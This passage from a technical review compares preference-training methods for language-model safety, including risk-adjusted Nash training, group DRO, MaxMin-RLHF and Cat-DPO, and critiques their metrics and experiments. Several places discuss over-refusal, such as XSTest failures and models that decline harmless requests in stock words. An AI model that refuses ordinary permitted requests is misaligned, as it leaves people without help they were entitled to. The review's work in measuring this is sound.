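| Ambiguous | 20% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Harmful | 15% | 60% | 68% | 20% |
| Severe | 5% | 30% | 65% | 20% |
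| **Average, original shares** | | **72.5%** | **69.5%** | |
| **Average, alternative shares** | | **63.0%** | **68.6%** | |

Model A leads by 3 points with the original shares and trails by almost 6 with the alternative ones, although neither model has changed. The models tie after a much smaller shift, in which severe prompts rise from 5% to about 13% and the other three strata keep their relative sizes.

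The right shares depend on where the model is used. The original shares might describe ordinary users, and the alternative shares might describe a service that attracts more abuse. A table of win rates by stratum, unlike a single average, lets readers apply their own weights.

### Summary metrics and their flaws

Long tables are hard to compare, so researchers also use summary metrics. The figures below are based on the original shares and on the assumption that each model's win rate is the same for every prompt within a stratum.

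| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| Win rate on the worst stratum | 30% | 65% |
| CVaR over the worst eighth of prompts | 48% | 67% |
| Mean rank across strata (1 is best) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Robustness ratio, worst eighth | 66% | 96% |

The worst-group score, which is the lowest win rate across strata, is easy to understand but tends to look worse as the number of strata grows. If a model's true win rate is 60% in each of 19 harm categories and the test has 25 prompts per category, the lowest measured rate will be about 42% on average. With four strata of 100 prompts each, it will be about 55%. Worst-group scores are therefore comparable only when the tests divide the data the same way.

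Horwitz and colleagues use a combined win rate, which counts a win only if an AI judge prefers the model's response and the cost model rates it safer than the rival's. This prevents a model from winning with a more helpful but less safe response. If preference and safety were unrelated, two evenly matched models would each score 25% rather than 50%, and half of all comparisons would have no winner. If the preferred response were always the less safe one, both would score zero. A low score on the Conflict stratum may therefore partly reflect the prompts. Because the measure compares safety only between the two responses, a model can also win with a harmful response if its rival's is worse.

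Calculating the CVaR of per-prompt win rates requires several comparisons for each prompt. Horwitz and colleagues use eight opponents. Five are versions of the model before preference training, sampled at temperatures from 0.1 (almost no randomness) to 3.0 (nearly incoherent), and three are small models from other families. The choice of opponents affects the result, because an opponent that loses almost every time raises the win rate on every prompt, including the worst ones.

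Measured CVaR is also biased downwards when there are few comparisons per prompt, because some prompts score poorly by chance. Suppose a model has a true win rate of 70% on every prompt. With eight independent comparisons per prompt, its measured CVaR over the worst eighth of prompts is about 43%. With 80 comparisons per prompt, it's about 62%. This bias affects all models, though not necessarily by the same amount.

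Horwitz and colleagues rank the methods on each stratum and average the ranks, so that one stratum with unusually large differences doesn't dominate. But ranks ignore the size of a lead. A method that beats its only rival by 0.1 points on three strata and loses by 30 on the fourth still gets the better mean rank, 1.25 against 1.75. Ranks also depend on which other methods are compared, and an average over four strata rests on only four numbers.

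The **robustness ratio** is CVaR divided by the average win rate. It is meant to show how far performance falls on the hardest prompts, but it can favour the worse model. Suppose one model wins 90% on average and 54% on its worst eighth of prompts, while another wins 60% and 42%. The first model is better by both measures, but its ratio is 60% and the other's is 70%. The first model's ratio would rise to 77% if it lost more often on easy prompts and its average fell to 70%.

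The ratio that Horwitz and colleagues calculate for the worst quarter of prompts also has a minimum that rises with the average win rate. A model that wins 90% on average must win at least 60% on its worst quarter, because it can't win more than 100% on the rest, so its ratio can't fall below 67%. A model that wins 60% on average could have a ratio of zero. A higher ratio may therefore come from a higher average without any deliberate improvement on hard prompts, so the ratio is useful only alongside the two win rates used to calculate it.

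### What 100 prompts can show

The worst eighth of 100 prompts is about 12 prompts, so a few unusual ones can change the result a lot. Suppose a model wins 80% of comparisons on most prompts but always loses on one prompt in ten. Its true CVaR over the worst eighth is 16%. A random sample of 100 prompts will typically contain between 7 and 13 of the prompts it always loses. With 7, the measured CVaR is 35%, and with 13 it is zero. Horwitz and colleagues tested on 100 prompts per stratum, and the error bars on CVaR over the worst eighth are between 5 and 12 percentage points for most of the models they trained.

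Testing two models on the same prompts removes some of this noise, because both get the same number of hard ones. But the eighth of prompts with the worst results can still differ between models. One model might do worst on medical questions and the other on requests for malware. Equal CVaR scores would not show this difference, which matters to anyone deploying the models.

Rare strata need their own samples. If severe prompts make up 5% of the data, a random test of 100 prompts contains about five of them. With one comparison per prompt, a win rate of 30% on those five has a standard error of about 20 points. A separate sample of 100 severe prompts reduces the standard error to less than 5 points. The developer can still weight each stratum by its original share of the data when computing the overall average.

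Dividing a sample into more subgroups leaves fewer prompts in each. If 100 prompts are spread evenly over 19 harm categories, each category has about five, and the worst quarter of those is little more than one prompt. A reliable robustness ratio for a single category would need a far larger test.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model on

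min over π, max over g, of L_g(π),

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Equivalently, an adversary chooses weights on the groups, and training minimises the weighted loss. The adversary puts all the weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) doesn't work by itself for large neural networks. These networks can fit their training data perfectly, so every group's training loss falls to almost zero and the adversary has no group left to emphasise. The worst group still does badly on new examples. Adding a stronger penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed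 high. A developer who uses group DRO therefore also has to control overfitting and check the result on held-out data from each group.

A soft minimum avoids putting all the weight on one group. It is the entropic risk from earlier, applied to groups, and it gives group g a weight proportional to

p_g exp(−τZ_g),

where p_g is the group's share of the data and Z_g its win rate. For Model A, the weights are:

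| Stratum | Win rate | τ = 0 | τ = 5 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 60% | 31% | 6% |
| Ambiguous | 70% | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| Harmful | 60% | 15% | 21% | 11% |
| Severe | 30% | 5% | 31% | 77% |

Model B's win rates are nearly equal across groups, so the severe stratum gets only 8% of the weight even at τ = 10. The soft minimum depends on how unequal the groups' win rates are, not just on the groups' sizes. B overtakes A on this measure once τ is slightly above 3.

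Horwitz and colleagues test two versions of group DRO, both with weights over the severity strata of PKU-SafeRLHF. One also applies CVaR across the groups. Like any reweighting of prompts, both versions leave the best answer to each prompt unchanged. Worst-group training can change the best answer when the groups are people who disagree about the same prompt.

### Group-robust preference optimisation

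*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to DPO and IPO. Its method, GRPO, is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, which has the same initials. The method adds a description of the group to each prompt, so that the model can answer different groups differently, and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest.

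Each training step has three parts:

1. The code picks a group in proportion to its size and draws one comparison from it.
2. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(ηNℓ/N_g), where ℓ is the loss on that comparison, N_g the group's size and N the size of the whole dataset, and then rescales all the weights to sum to one.
3. It updates the policy with a gradient multiplied by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

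The factor N/N_g compensates for the code drawing small groups less often. The weights depend on accumulated losses, so a persistent gap has a growing effect. For example, if two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay 0.3 apart, the group with the higher loss has about 20 times the other's weight after 100 steps with η = 0.1. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, when only the model's final layer is trainable, the worst-group loss of the averaged policy parameters approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps.

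The first test of the group-robust method used simulated preferences from two groups, with 300 comparisons and 20 random seeds. The main alternative was importance sampling, which gives each comparison a weight inversely proportional to its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, importance sampling did nearly as well as the group-robust method. When the groups were equal in size but had different preferences, importance sampling had no effect, while the group-robust method still reduced the worst group's loss.

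The language-model experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Over five seeds, the group-robust version of IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group than ordinary IPO, and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups.

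During training the method shifted weight to groups 2 and 5. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which both have more data than India or China, so a shortage of data was probably not the cause. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the base model was already worse at predicting these groups' answers.

In the experiment's comparisons, the winner for each country is always that country's most popular answer, and the loser is another answer picked at random. A question on which a country splits 51 to 49 therefore looks unanimous, so the method can protect a country from being outvoted by other countries but can't protect a minority within it.

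Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that focusing on the worst group may lower average performance. They propose a parameter to control the trade-off between worst-group and average performance, but leave open how to set it.

### One policy for every group

In the same year, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, studied a harder case in which a single policy has to serve everyone without knowing who is asking. They train a separate reward model r_u for each group u and look for the policy that maximises

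min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the code finds the group with the lowest expected reward and makes a PPO update on that group's reward model.

The method can also infer the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats the process. In an experiment with annotators simulated by GPT-4, this sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. Real populations are likely to be harder to sort, because the experiment had two groups with clearly different preferences and the developers knew there were two.

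The same experiment shows how an ordinary reward model neglects a minority. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of majority to minority annotators and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. They then trained Tulu 2 7B, an open-weight model, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the original's according to each group's preferences.

| Training | Reward accuracy: majority | Reward accuracy: minority | Win rate: majority | Win rate: minority |
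|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The single reward model predicts the minority's choices no better than chance even at a majority-to-minority ratio of 2:1. At 10:1 it is wrong more often than right, so training on it pushes the policy away from what the minority wants.

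MaxMin-RLHF has the highest minority win rate, but the comparison with the 10:1 model overstates its advantage. Its reward models appear to have been trained on evenly split data, so the 1:1 model is a fairer baseline. Compared with that model, MaxMin-RLHF raises the minority's win rate by 8 points here and by 2 to 3 points on two other pairs of groups. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The reward-accuracy figures are stronger evidence that the problem exists than the win rates are that MaxMin-RLHF solves it.

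Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero, which is a problem for an objective that maximises the lowest reward across groups. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model may stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. The "alignment gap", which Chakraborty and colleagues define elsewhere in the paper, avoids this problem. It is the difference between the reward that a policy trained for one group alone would achieve for that group and the reward that the shared policy achieves. Any added constant cancels in the difference, so minimising the largest gap would be a sounder objective.

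Later work mainly addresses compute requirements and stability. *MPO* (2025), which is unrelated to magnetic preference optimisation, argues that MaxMin-RLHF is unstable because it balances competing rewards, and compute-intensive because it trains several reward models. *MPO* instead mixes policies that have already been trained. The survey by Cai and colleagues lists further group-robust methods from 2026, and notes that all methods of this kind depend strongly on how they combine the groups' interests into one objective.

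### A safety margin for each harm category

SafeDPO, described in the previous section, subtracts the same margin Δ from the score gap of every pair with one safe and one unsafe response. *BSO* (2026) points out that this margin is a heuristic and doesn't follow from the training objective. A single value also treats all harm categories alike, even if the model has learned to refuse requests for weapons but still leaks private information.

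*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single safety requirement with one for each category of harm. Each category has its own margin, which increases while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and decreases once the model improves. Safe RLHF similarly adjusts a weight on harm, but uses one weight for all categories.

Suppose the score gap in SafeDPO's loss has reached 8 for pairs in two categories. A pair in the category with Δ = 10 still contributes 88% of its maximum gradient, while a pair in the category with Δ = 2 contributes about 0.2%, so training has almost stopped for the second category. An adaptive margin can therefore direct most of the remaining training to the categories that need it.

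Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six other preference-learning methods on two base models. They report better overall helpfulness and harmlessness and a smaller gap between the best and worst harm categories. Their published scores include 8.47 and 8.22 for helpfulness on two PKU-SafeRLHF test sets and a compliance rate of 77.5% on XSTest. If compliance means answering the harmless prompts, the model failed to answer 22.5% of them. SafeDPO refused 12.4% in the test described earlier, although the base models and judges may differ. None of these scores measures differences between harm categories, and reducing those differences is the main reason for using Cat-DPO.

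*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler division, between harmful and harmless prompts, to prevent unnecessary refusals. Its reward prioritises safety on harmful prompts. On harmless ones it also considers usefulness and honesty, and the formula includes a minimum so that safety alone can't earn a high reward. For example, a refusal that scored 1 for safety, 1 for honesty and 0 for usefulness would have an average of 0.67 but a minimum of 0. The method also applies the KL penalty only on harmless prompts, which keeps ordinary behaviour close to the original model's while allowing large changes in how the model responds to harmful requests.

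### Can one small group take control?

Critics of worst-group training object that one small or noisy group can determine the result for everyone. Suppose the annotators in one group choose at random. No policy can reduce that group's expected DPO loss below 0.69, while the loss for other groups could fall to 0.31. Once the other groups are below 0.69, improving them further does not improve the worst-group objective, and the adversary puts all its weight on the random labels.

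The same can happen with accurate labels. A strict worst-group objective favours a change that raises the worst group's win rate from 50% to 51%, even if it lowers every other group's from 90% to 51%. A group may also exploit this objective by misreporting its preferences to appear badly served. Cai and colleagues discuss research on annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the model.

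Several remedies limit a group's influence:

- **Cap the weight.** CVaR across groups with α = 0.25 gives a group with 5% of the data no more than 20% of the weight.
- **Combine the worst group with the average.** The trade-off parameter that Ramesh and colleagues propose does this, and the soft minimum has a similar effect.
- **Measure the shortfall.** If the developer compares each group's loss with the best achievable loss for that group, random annotators no longer look badly served, because no model could do better for them. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the best achievable loss, usually by training a separate model for each group.
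- **Collect more data.** More comparisons from a small group reduce the chance that it ranks worst by bad luck, though they don't help if its labels are systematically wrong.

How much influence a small group should have also depends on what it represents. A developer may want a small stratum of severely dangerous prompts to have a large influence, since a rare failure there can do more harm than many failures elsewhere. There is less reason to let 5% of users decide the answer for the other 95% when the groups differ in taste.

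Systematic labelling errors remain a problem even in a dangerous category. If a classifier keeps flagging harmless answers in one category, an adaptive margin would keep increasing and could teach the model to refuse ordinary questions about it. Removing the category, as *DACE* does with sexual content, prevents this but also removes the extra protection against real failures there.

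## How did Nash and risk-adjusted training compare on the same data?

Horwitz and colleagues trained ordinary and risk-adjusted Nash models on the same data, PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same starting model. They conclude that risk adjustment makes a model more reliable on difficult prompts without lowering its average performance. Their results give some support to the claim about reliability on prompts with severe safety violations, but risk adjustment probably did not cause the largest improvement they report.

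### How the experiment worked

The starting model was Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, further fine-tuned on example instructions and answers. Preference training used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. Each run on a single GPU took 4,680 steps of 64 examples, or ten passes through about 30,000 examples.

PairJudge, a preference model, judged the responses. In neutral online IPO, the training target for a response depends on its average win rate against responses from the current model. The risk-adjusted version samples eight of those responses and replaces the average win rate with entropic risk or CVaR. With eight samples, CVaR at α = 0.25 is the mean of the two worst results, and CVaR at α = 0.125 is the worst result.

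The training objective therefore depends on how a response does against different opponents, while the tests identify prompts on which the model does badly. The opponent-risk objective does not single out difficult prompts, so any improvement on them is indirect.

For the tests, each model generated four responses to every prompt, and Horwitz and colleagues compared these with responses from the eight opponents described earlier. The Random, Conflict and Severity 3 strata had 100 prompts each, and the low-severity stratum had 136. The researchers again used PairJudge to identify the preferred response, and they used a separate cost model, not used in training, to identify the safer one. The combined win rate counts a comparison as a win only if the model's response was both preferred and safer.

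### Results on the worst prompts

The table shows the combined win rate, in per cent, on the worst eighth of prompts in each stratum. "Neutral" models optimise the average win rate.

| Training | Random | Conflict | Severity 3 | Low severity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.5 ± 1.6 | 2.4 ± 1.8 | 1.9 ± 1.8 | 2.4 ± 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Online IPO, neutral | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 | 42.2 |
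| Nash-MD, neutral | 22.9 ± 7.8 | 28.0 ± 7.1 | 52.5 ± 5.3 | 39.2 ± 6.0 | 35.7 |
| EGPO, neutral | 27.9 ± 8.3 | 32.4 ± 7.9 | 54.9 ± 5.2 | 41.2 ± 6.3 | 39.1 |
| Online IPO, entropic, τ = 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 | 42.9 |
| Online IPO, entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 | 48.0 |
| EGPO, entropic, τ = 5 | 36.8 ± 10.9 | 34.1 ± 7.0 | 57.2 ± 5.5 | 44.5 ± 6.7 | 43.2 |
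| Online IPO, CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 | 45.0 |
| Online IPO, CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 | 42.6 |

Online IPO with entropic risk at τ = 10 scored highest in every stratum. It beat neutral online IPO by 10.0 points on Random prompts, 6.5 on Conflict, 3.7 on Severity 3 and 2.8 on low severity. The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the risk adjustment, since the three neutral methods differed by 6.5 points on average. EGPO's look-ahead step gave no clear advantage over online IPO here, although EGPO has the better convergence theory.

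The other risk settings did much worse. The next table shows the change in CVaR over the worst quarter of prompts, in percentage points, relative to neutral online IPO.

| Training | Random | Conflict | Severity 3 | Low severity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO, entropic, τ = 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Online IPO, entropic, τ = 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +5.0 |
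| EGPO, entropic, τ = 5 | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 | +0.2 |
| Online IPO, CVaR, α = 0.25 | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| Online IPO, CVaR, α = 0.125 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | +0.3 |

Only τ = 10 improved on the neutral model in all four strata. The others all did worse than the neutral model on low-severity prompts, and two also did worse on Severity 3. The comparison is a little unfair to EGPO because the baseline uses a different algorithm. Compared with neutral EGPO, risk-adjusted EGPO gained 1.7 to 8.9 points on the worst eighth of prompts in every stratum.

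For τ = 10, the advantage of risk-trained models grows further into the tail only on Random prompts, where it rises from 6.6 points on the worst quarter to 10.0 on the worst eighth. It hardly changes on Conflict and Severity 3 prompts, and it shrinks slightly on low-severity prompts. Horwitz and colleagues write that it grows in all four strata. Averaged over the five settings, the gain is 4.7 points on Random prompts and 2.2 on Conflict prompts, although they describe the gains as largest on Conflict prompts.

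The robustness ratio, which divides CVaR over the worst quarter by the average win rate, gives a similar ranking. Averaged over the strata, it was 69.7% for τ = 10, between 66.1% and 67.6% for the other risk settings, and 65.6% for neutral online IPO. Three of the five risk settings had lower ratios than neutral online IPO on both severity strata.

The published ratios of CVaR to average win rate, together with the rise in CVaR, show that the model trained with τ = 10 did better on average as well as on its worst prompts. On Random prompts, τ = 10 raised the ratio from 55.6% to 61.9%, a relative increase of about 11%. If the average had stayed the same, CVaR would also have risen by about 11%. CVaR rose by 6.6 points, which is an 11% increase only if the neutral model's CVaR was about 58%. With a ratio of 55.6%, that would require an average win rate above 100%, so the average must have risen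 too. The same calculation gives the same result in the other three strata.

### One opponent sample or eight

A general improvement could come from a less noisy training signal. The neutral models in both tables used one opponent response per update, whereas the risk-adjusted method used eight. Averaging eight independent comparisons cuts the random error in an estimated win rate by a factor of about 2.8, whether or not the method adjusts for risk. The tables therefore don't show how much of any improvement came from the risk measure rather than the extra samples. The extra samples also require more calls to the judge, so the claim that risk adjustment adds no computational overhead holds only against a neutral method that already uses eight responses.

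Horwitz and colleagues trained neutral online IPO and EGPO models with eight samples and report the results mainly as plots in the appendix. On Random prompts, the plots show little difference between the neutral and risk-adjusted models. On Conflict prompts, the risk-adjusted models did better on safety and on the combined measure, mostly in the middle of the distribution. The difference was clearest on Severity 3, where the neutral models had more prompts with very low win rates. Low-severity prompts showed the same pattern to a smaller degree.

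This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the tables, where the gain from τ = 10 was largest on Random prompts and smaller on the two severity strata. The advantage on Random prompts largely disappears once the neutral models also have eight samples, so the extra samples are the most likely explanation for much of the 10-point lead, although chance may have contributed.

The advantage on Severity 3 remains in this comparison, but two other differences could have affected it. The first is that the risk-trained methods used a sampler that put at least four examples from each severity group into every batch. This probably had little effect. If severe examples make up about 7% of the training data, as severe responses do in PKU-SafeRLHF, an ordinary batch of 64 would contain 4.4 of them on average, and the sampler would raise that to about 5.

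Drift from the starting model is harder to rule out as an explanation for the improvement. The risk-adjusted online IPO models moved slightly further from it than the neutral ones did, although all the methods used the same settings. One reason may be that risk adjustment can enlarge the differences between responses. In the earlier example with responses R and S, the gap between their average win rates was 0.05, but the gap between their entropic risks at τ = 10 was 0.26. IPO divides this gap by β to set its target, so the same β can produce a much larger change under risk adjustment. A neutral model with a weaker KL penalty might therefore achieve some of the same improvement.

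### Are the risk-adjusted models better on everything?

Horwitz and colleagues call the risk-adjusted methods "Pareto-dominant", which means at least as good as the neutral methods on every measure and better on at least one. This is false of the family as a whole, because four of the five settings in the second table did worse than neutral online IPO in at least one stratum. The claim is more likely to hold for τ = 10 alone.

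Even on Random prompts, the paper gives two accounts that are hard to reconcile. The main text reports that τ = 10 and CVaR at α = 0.25 matched or beat the eight-sample neutral online IPO model against every opponent and on all three measures, with safety differences of 1 to 3 points. The appendix reports that the eight-sample neutral models and the group-weighted models had the highest average safety and combined win rates. If the appendix is right, risk adjustment gave up a little average performance for more consistency. Many developers would accept that exchange, but it means risk adjustment was not at least as good on every measure.

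The mean ranks suggest the same thing. Ranked by CVaR over the worst quarter of prompts, the τ = 10 model had a mean rank of 1.2 ± 0.4 across the four strata, and the CVaR model (α = 0.25) had 2.5 ± 0.5. These figures fit three first places and one second place for τ = 10, and two second places and two third places for the CVaR model. Since the CVaR model never came first, another model must have beaten τ = 10 in one stratum. Of the eight policies the appendix lists, only the neutral models with eight samples and the group-weighted models are plausible candidates.

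The paper also reports no statistically significant drop in the preference win rate, but a test of 100 prompts could easily miss a small drop. If win rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a true loss of 2 points would usually not be statistically significant.

Some of the highest scores depend on weak opponents. The τ = 10 model had a combined win rate of 82.2% against the starting model on Random prompts, and 99.2% against what the paper calls the strongest of the temperature variants. "Strongest" probably refers to the temperature setting, since the appendix describes the high-temperature versions as the easiest opponents, which every method beat on nearly every prompt. Against the low-temperature versions and the three models from other families, robustness ratios ranged from about 40% to 80%,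 and the risk-adjusted models consistently led.

Comparisons with EGPO need similar caution. The tables also include a publicly released EGPO model, which scored between 4.8% and 11.0% on the worst eighth of prompts, while the version Horwitz and colleagues retrained with the same algorithm scored between 27.9% and 54.9%. Most of the appendix plots appear to use the public model, so the very large leads over "EGPO" in those plots reflect differences in how each team trained its model more than the effect of risk adjustment.

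### Weighting by severity instead of by opponent

The experiment also included two models labelled as group DRO, but the plain version gave the safe, minor, moderate and severe groups fixed weights in the ratio 1:2:4:8 instead of using an adversary to shift weight towards the worst group. The severe group therefore kept 53% of the total weight even after performance on severe examples improved. The second version applied CVaR across the same groups.

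Both models did better than the neutral online IPO model on the severity strata but worse than the opponent-risk models. Horwitz and colleagues take this as evidence that weighting by prompt group and adjusting for opponents are complementary, but supporting that conclusion would require a model trained with both, and they report none. The result also doesn't show that opponent-risk training beats true worst-group training, because fixed weights of 53% on severe examples may have been a poor choice.

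The results by harm type are too noisy to support the paper's conclusion that the improvement is uniform across types. The risk-adjusted models had robustness ratios of at least 60% on most of the ten categories in the Random stratum and at least 64% on most of the seventeen in the Severity 3 stratum, but Severity 3 had only about six prompts per category.

### More consistent responses

The risk-adjusted models also gave more consistent answers. Across four answers to the same prompt, the variance in their win rate was three to five times lower than for the starting model and the public EGPO model.

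Much of that reduction could come from winning more often. If each comparison is a win or a loss, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. The variance is 0.25 at p = 50% and between a third and a fifth of that at 91% to 95%. Above 50%, a model that wins more often will have lower variance even if it wasn't trained to be consistent.

The eight-sample neutral models are a more informative comparison. They won about as often as the risk-adjusted models, or slightly more often, but their results varied more. The τ = 10 model had the lowest variance on both preference and safety, and the ordering was the same on Severity 3. This fits the training, in which either risk measure lowers the value of a response whose win rate depends heavily on the opponent.

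Consistency is useful when a rare bad answer would do serious harm. It can also mean that the model makes the same mistake every time or has learned a standard refusal. Horwitz and colleagues report neither a refusal rate nor a separate helpfulness score, so readers can't tell from their results whether a model handles dangerous requests well or declines them all in the same words.

### The judge and the error bars

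PairJudge supplied the training signal and also judged the preference comparisons in the tests. A high preference win rate may therefore partly reflect PairJudge's errors, which the model could have learned to exploit over ten passes through the data. The main text mentions tests with preference models not used in training, but all the reported preference judgements came from PairJudge.

The safety comparisons are more trustworthy because training did not use the cost model. However, the cost model isn't fully independent of PairJudge. PairJudge was trained partly on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels, and the cost model comes from the same research programme, so the two may make some of the same errors. Shared training data also make one response more likely to be rated both "preferred" and "safer", which raises the combined win rate.

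The meaning of the error bars is unclear. The main text describes them as standard deviations across an unstated number of runs, but the appendix describes them as 95% confidence intervals calculated by resampling. The second reading is more favourable if the figures come from single runs. On that reading, the 10-point lead on Random prompts has a standard error of about 8 points, assuming the two models' errors are independent. The leads in the other strata could also easily be due to chance. A paired analysis might give smaller errors, because all the models answered the same prompts, but the paper does not report one.

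Some of the top risk-adjusted model's lead is probably luck, because its setting was picked from several without a separate set of prompts for choosing. Horwitz and colleagues trained online IPO models with entropic risk at τ = 1, 2, 5 and 10 and with CVaR at α = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, along with risk-adjusted versions of EGPO. They published test scores for only some of these. The best setting, τ = 10, was at the edge of the range they tried and gained 5.0 points, compared with 0.7 for τ = 5. For CVaR, by contrast, the more cautious setting did worse, possibly because CVaR at α = 0.125 relies on a single opponent response, which makes the training signal noisy.

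The paper also lists no language model trained with the bias correction that Horwitz and colleagues propose for EGPO, which tracks the bias in small-sample estimates of entropic risk and subtracts it during training. In a simulated preference game, the correction reduced the remaining squared error by a factor of 50 to 100 with 15 samples per update, but the benefit had almost disappeared at 130. The language models used only eight samples, where the correction should matter most. The best-performing model used the plain online IPO update.

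### What a cleaner comparison would need

The most important change would be to give every method the same number of opponent samples and the same sampler, so that only the risk measure differs. Chittepu and colleagues used the equal-weights version of RAD as a control of this kind. A control for the preference game would also have to match how far each model moves from the starting model, for example by tuning β separately for each method and comparing models with equal KL divergence.

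The test would need many more prompts. If the published error bars are 95% intervals, reliably detecting a 5-point difference on the worst eighth of Random prompts would take about 2,000 prompts instead of 100, though a paired analysis could reduce that number. Each method would also need several training runs, because resampling prompts doesn't measure random variation between training runs. The experimenters would have to choose τ and α on one set of prompts and report results on another.

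Other judges, preferably including people, should decide the final comparisons. They should rate helpfulness separately from safety, and the test should include harmless requests that look dangerous, so that indiscriminate refusal counts against a model. Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one dataset at a small scale and that the best risk settings probably depend on the domain. They expect the general pattern to hold for larger models, but nobody appears to have tested this. The code is public, so a replication is practical, but no independent replication or later version of the study seems to have appeared.

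### Other head-to-head tests

Ahmed and colleagues provide the nearest comparison, but their method is meant to protect against errors in the preference model or a change in whose preferences count. It trains a policy against an adversary that picks the opponent and can also alter the preference probabilities within a fixed budget. Horwitz and colleagues instead assume that the probabilities are correct and adjust for variation between opponents.

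The comparison between this robust policy and Nash-MD covered three settings. In small games with a fixed list of responses, the robust policy had a better worst-case result on every prompt when the test allowed preferences to be altered as much as training had assumed. In the second setting, the task was to choose among several continuations of a film review, with groups of annotators who disagreed, and the robust policy beat Nash-MD under most of the altered preferences. In the third, outside AI judges preferred the robust policy's summaries in five of six configurations. Performance under the original preferences stayed about the same.

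Using outside judges avoids one weakness of the experiment by Horwitz and colleagues. But if the two methods were equally good and the six configurations were independent, a given method would still win at least five of the six by chance about 11% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues say that the experiments illustrate the method and do not verify the theory behind it.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) studies CVaR in reward-based fine-tuning, where the risk lies in the variation among a model's responses to a prompt. The training involves no opponent, so the paper can't show whether risk adjustment improves Nash training.

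## Why do methods trade off safety and helpfulness differently?

The Nash models in the previous section had no separate measure of harm in their objective, so they learned about safety only through PairJudge, a judge trained partly on safety labels. In general, a method's balance between safety and helpfulness depends on which labels inform its objective, what it averages before optimising, whether extra helpfulness can offset extra harm, and how far the KL penalty lets the model move from the reference model.

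### One prompt under every objective

This example adds a refusal, N, to the full answer F and the partial answer P from the section on constraints. F is harmful 20% of the time, P is harmful 2% of the time, and N is never harmful. We assume the judge prefers F to P with probability 0.6, F to N with probability 0.9, and P to N with probability 0.8. Each row of the table gives one response's win rates.

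| Response | Against F | Against P | Against N |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| P | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| N | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

F beats both alternatives, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy always answers F. Adjusting for risk over opponents doesn't change this, because F's win rate is 0.1 higher than P's against every opponent, and CVaR and entropic risk both rise by exactly 0.1 when every payoff rises by 0.1. F therefore keeps the same lead over P however strong the risk aversion. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the KL-regularised policy answers F 72% of the time, P 27% and N 1%, with or without the risk adjustment. Other win rates could change the size of F's lead, but P could not overtake F as long as F did at least as well against every opponent. This kind of risk adjustment therefore adds safety only if the judge's preferences already favour it.

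Measuring risk over annotators, which the framework of Horwitz and colleagues also allows, can reverse the choice. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer F to P with probability 0.7 and the other 20% do so with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.6. But over each policy's worst fifth of annotators, F scores 0.2 against P and P scores 0.3 against F, so P is the better choice by this measure.

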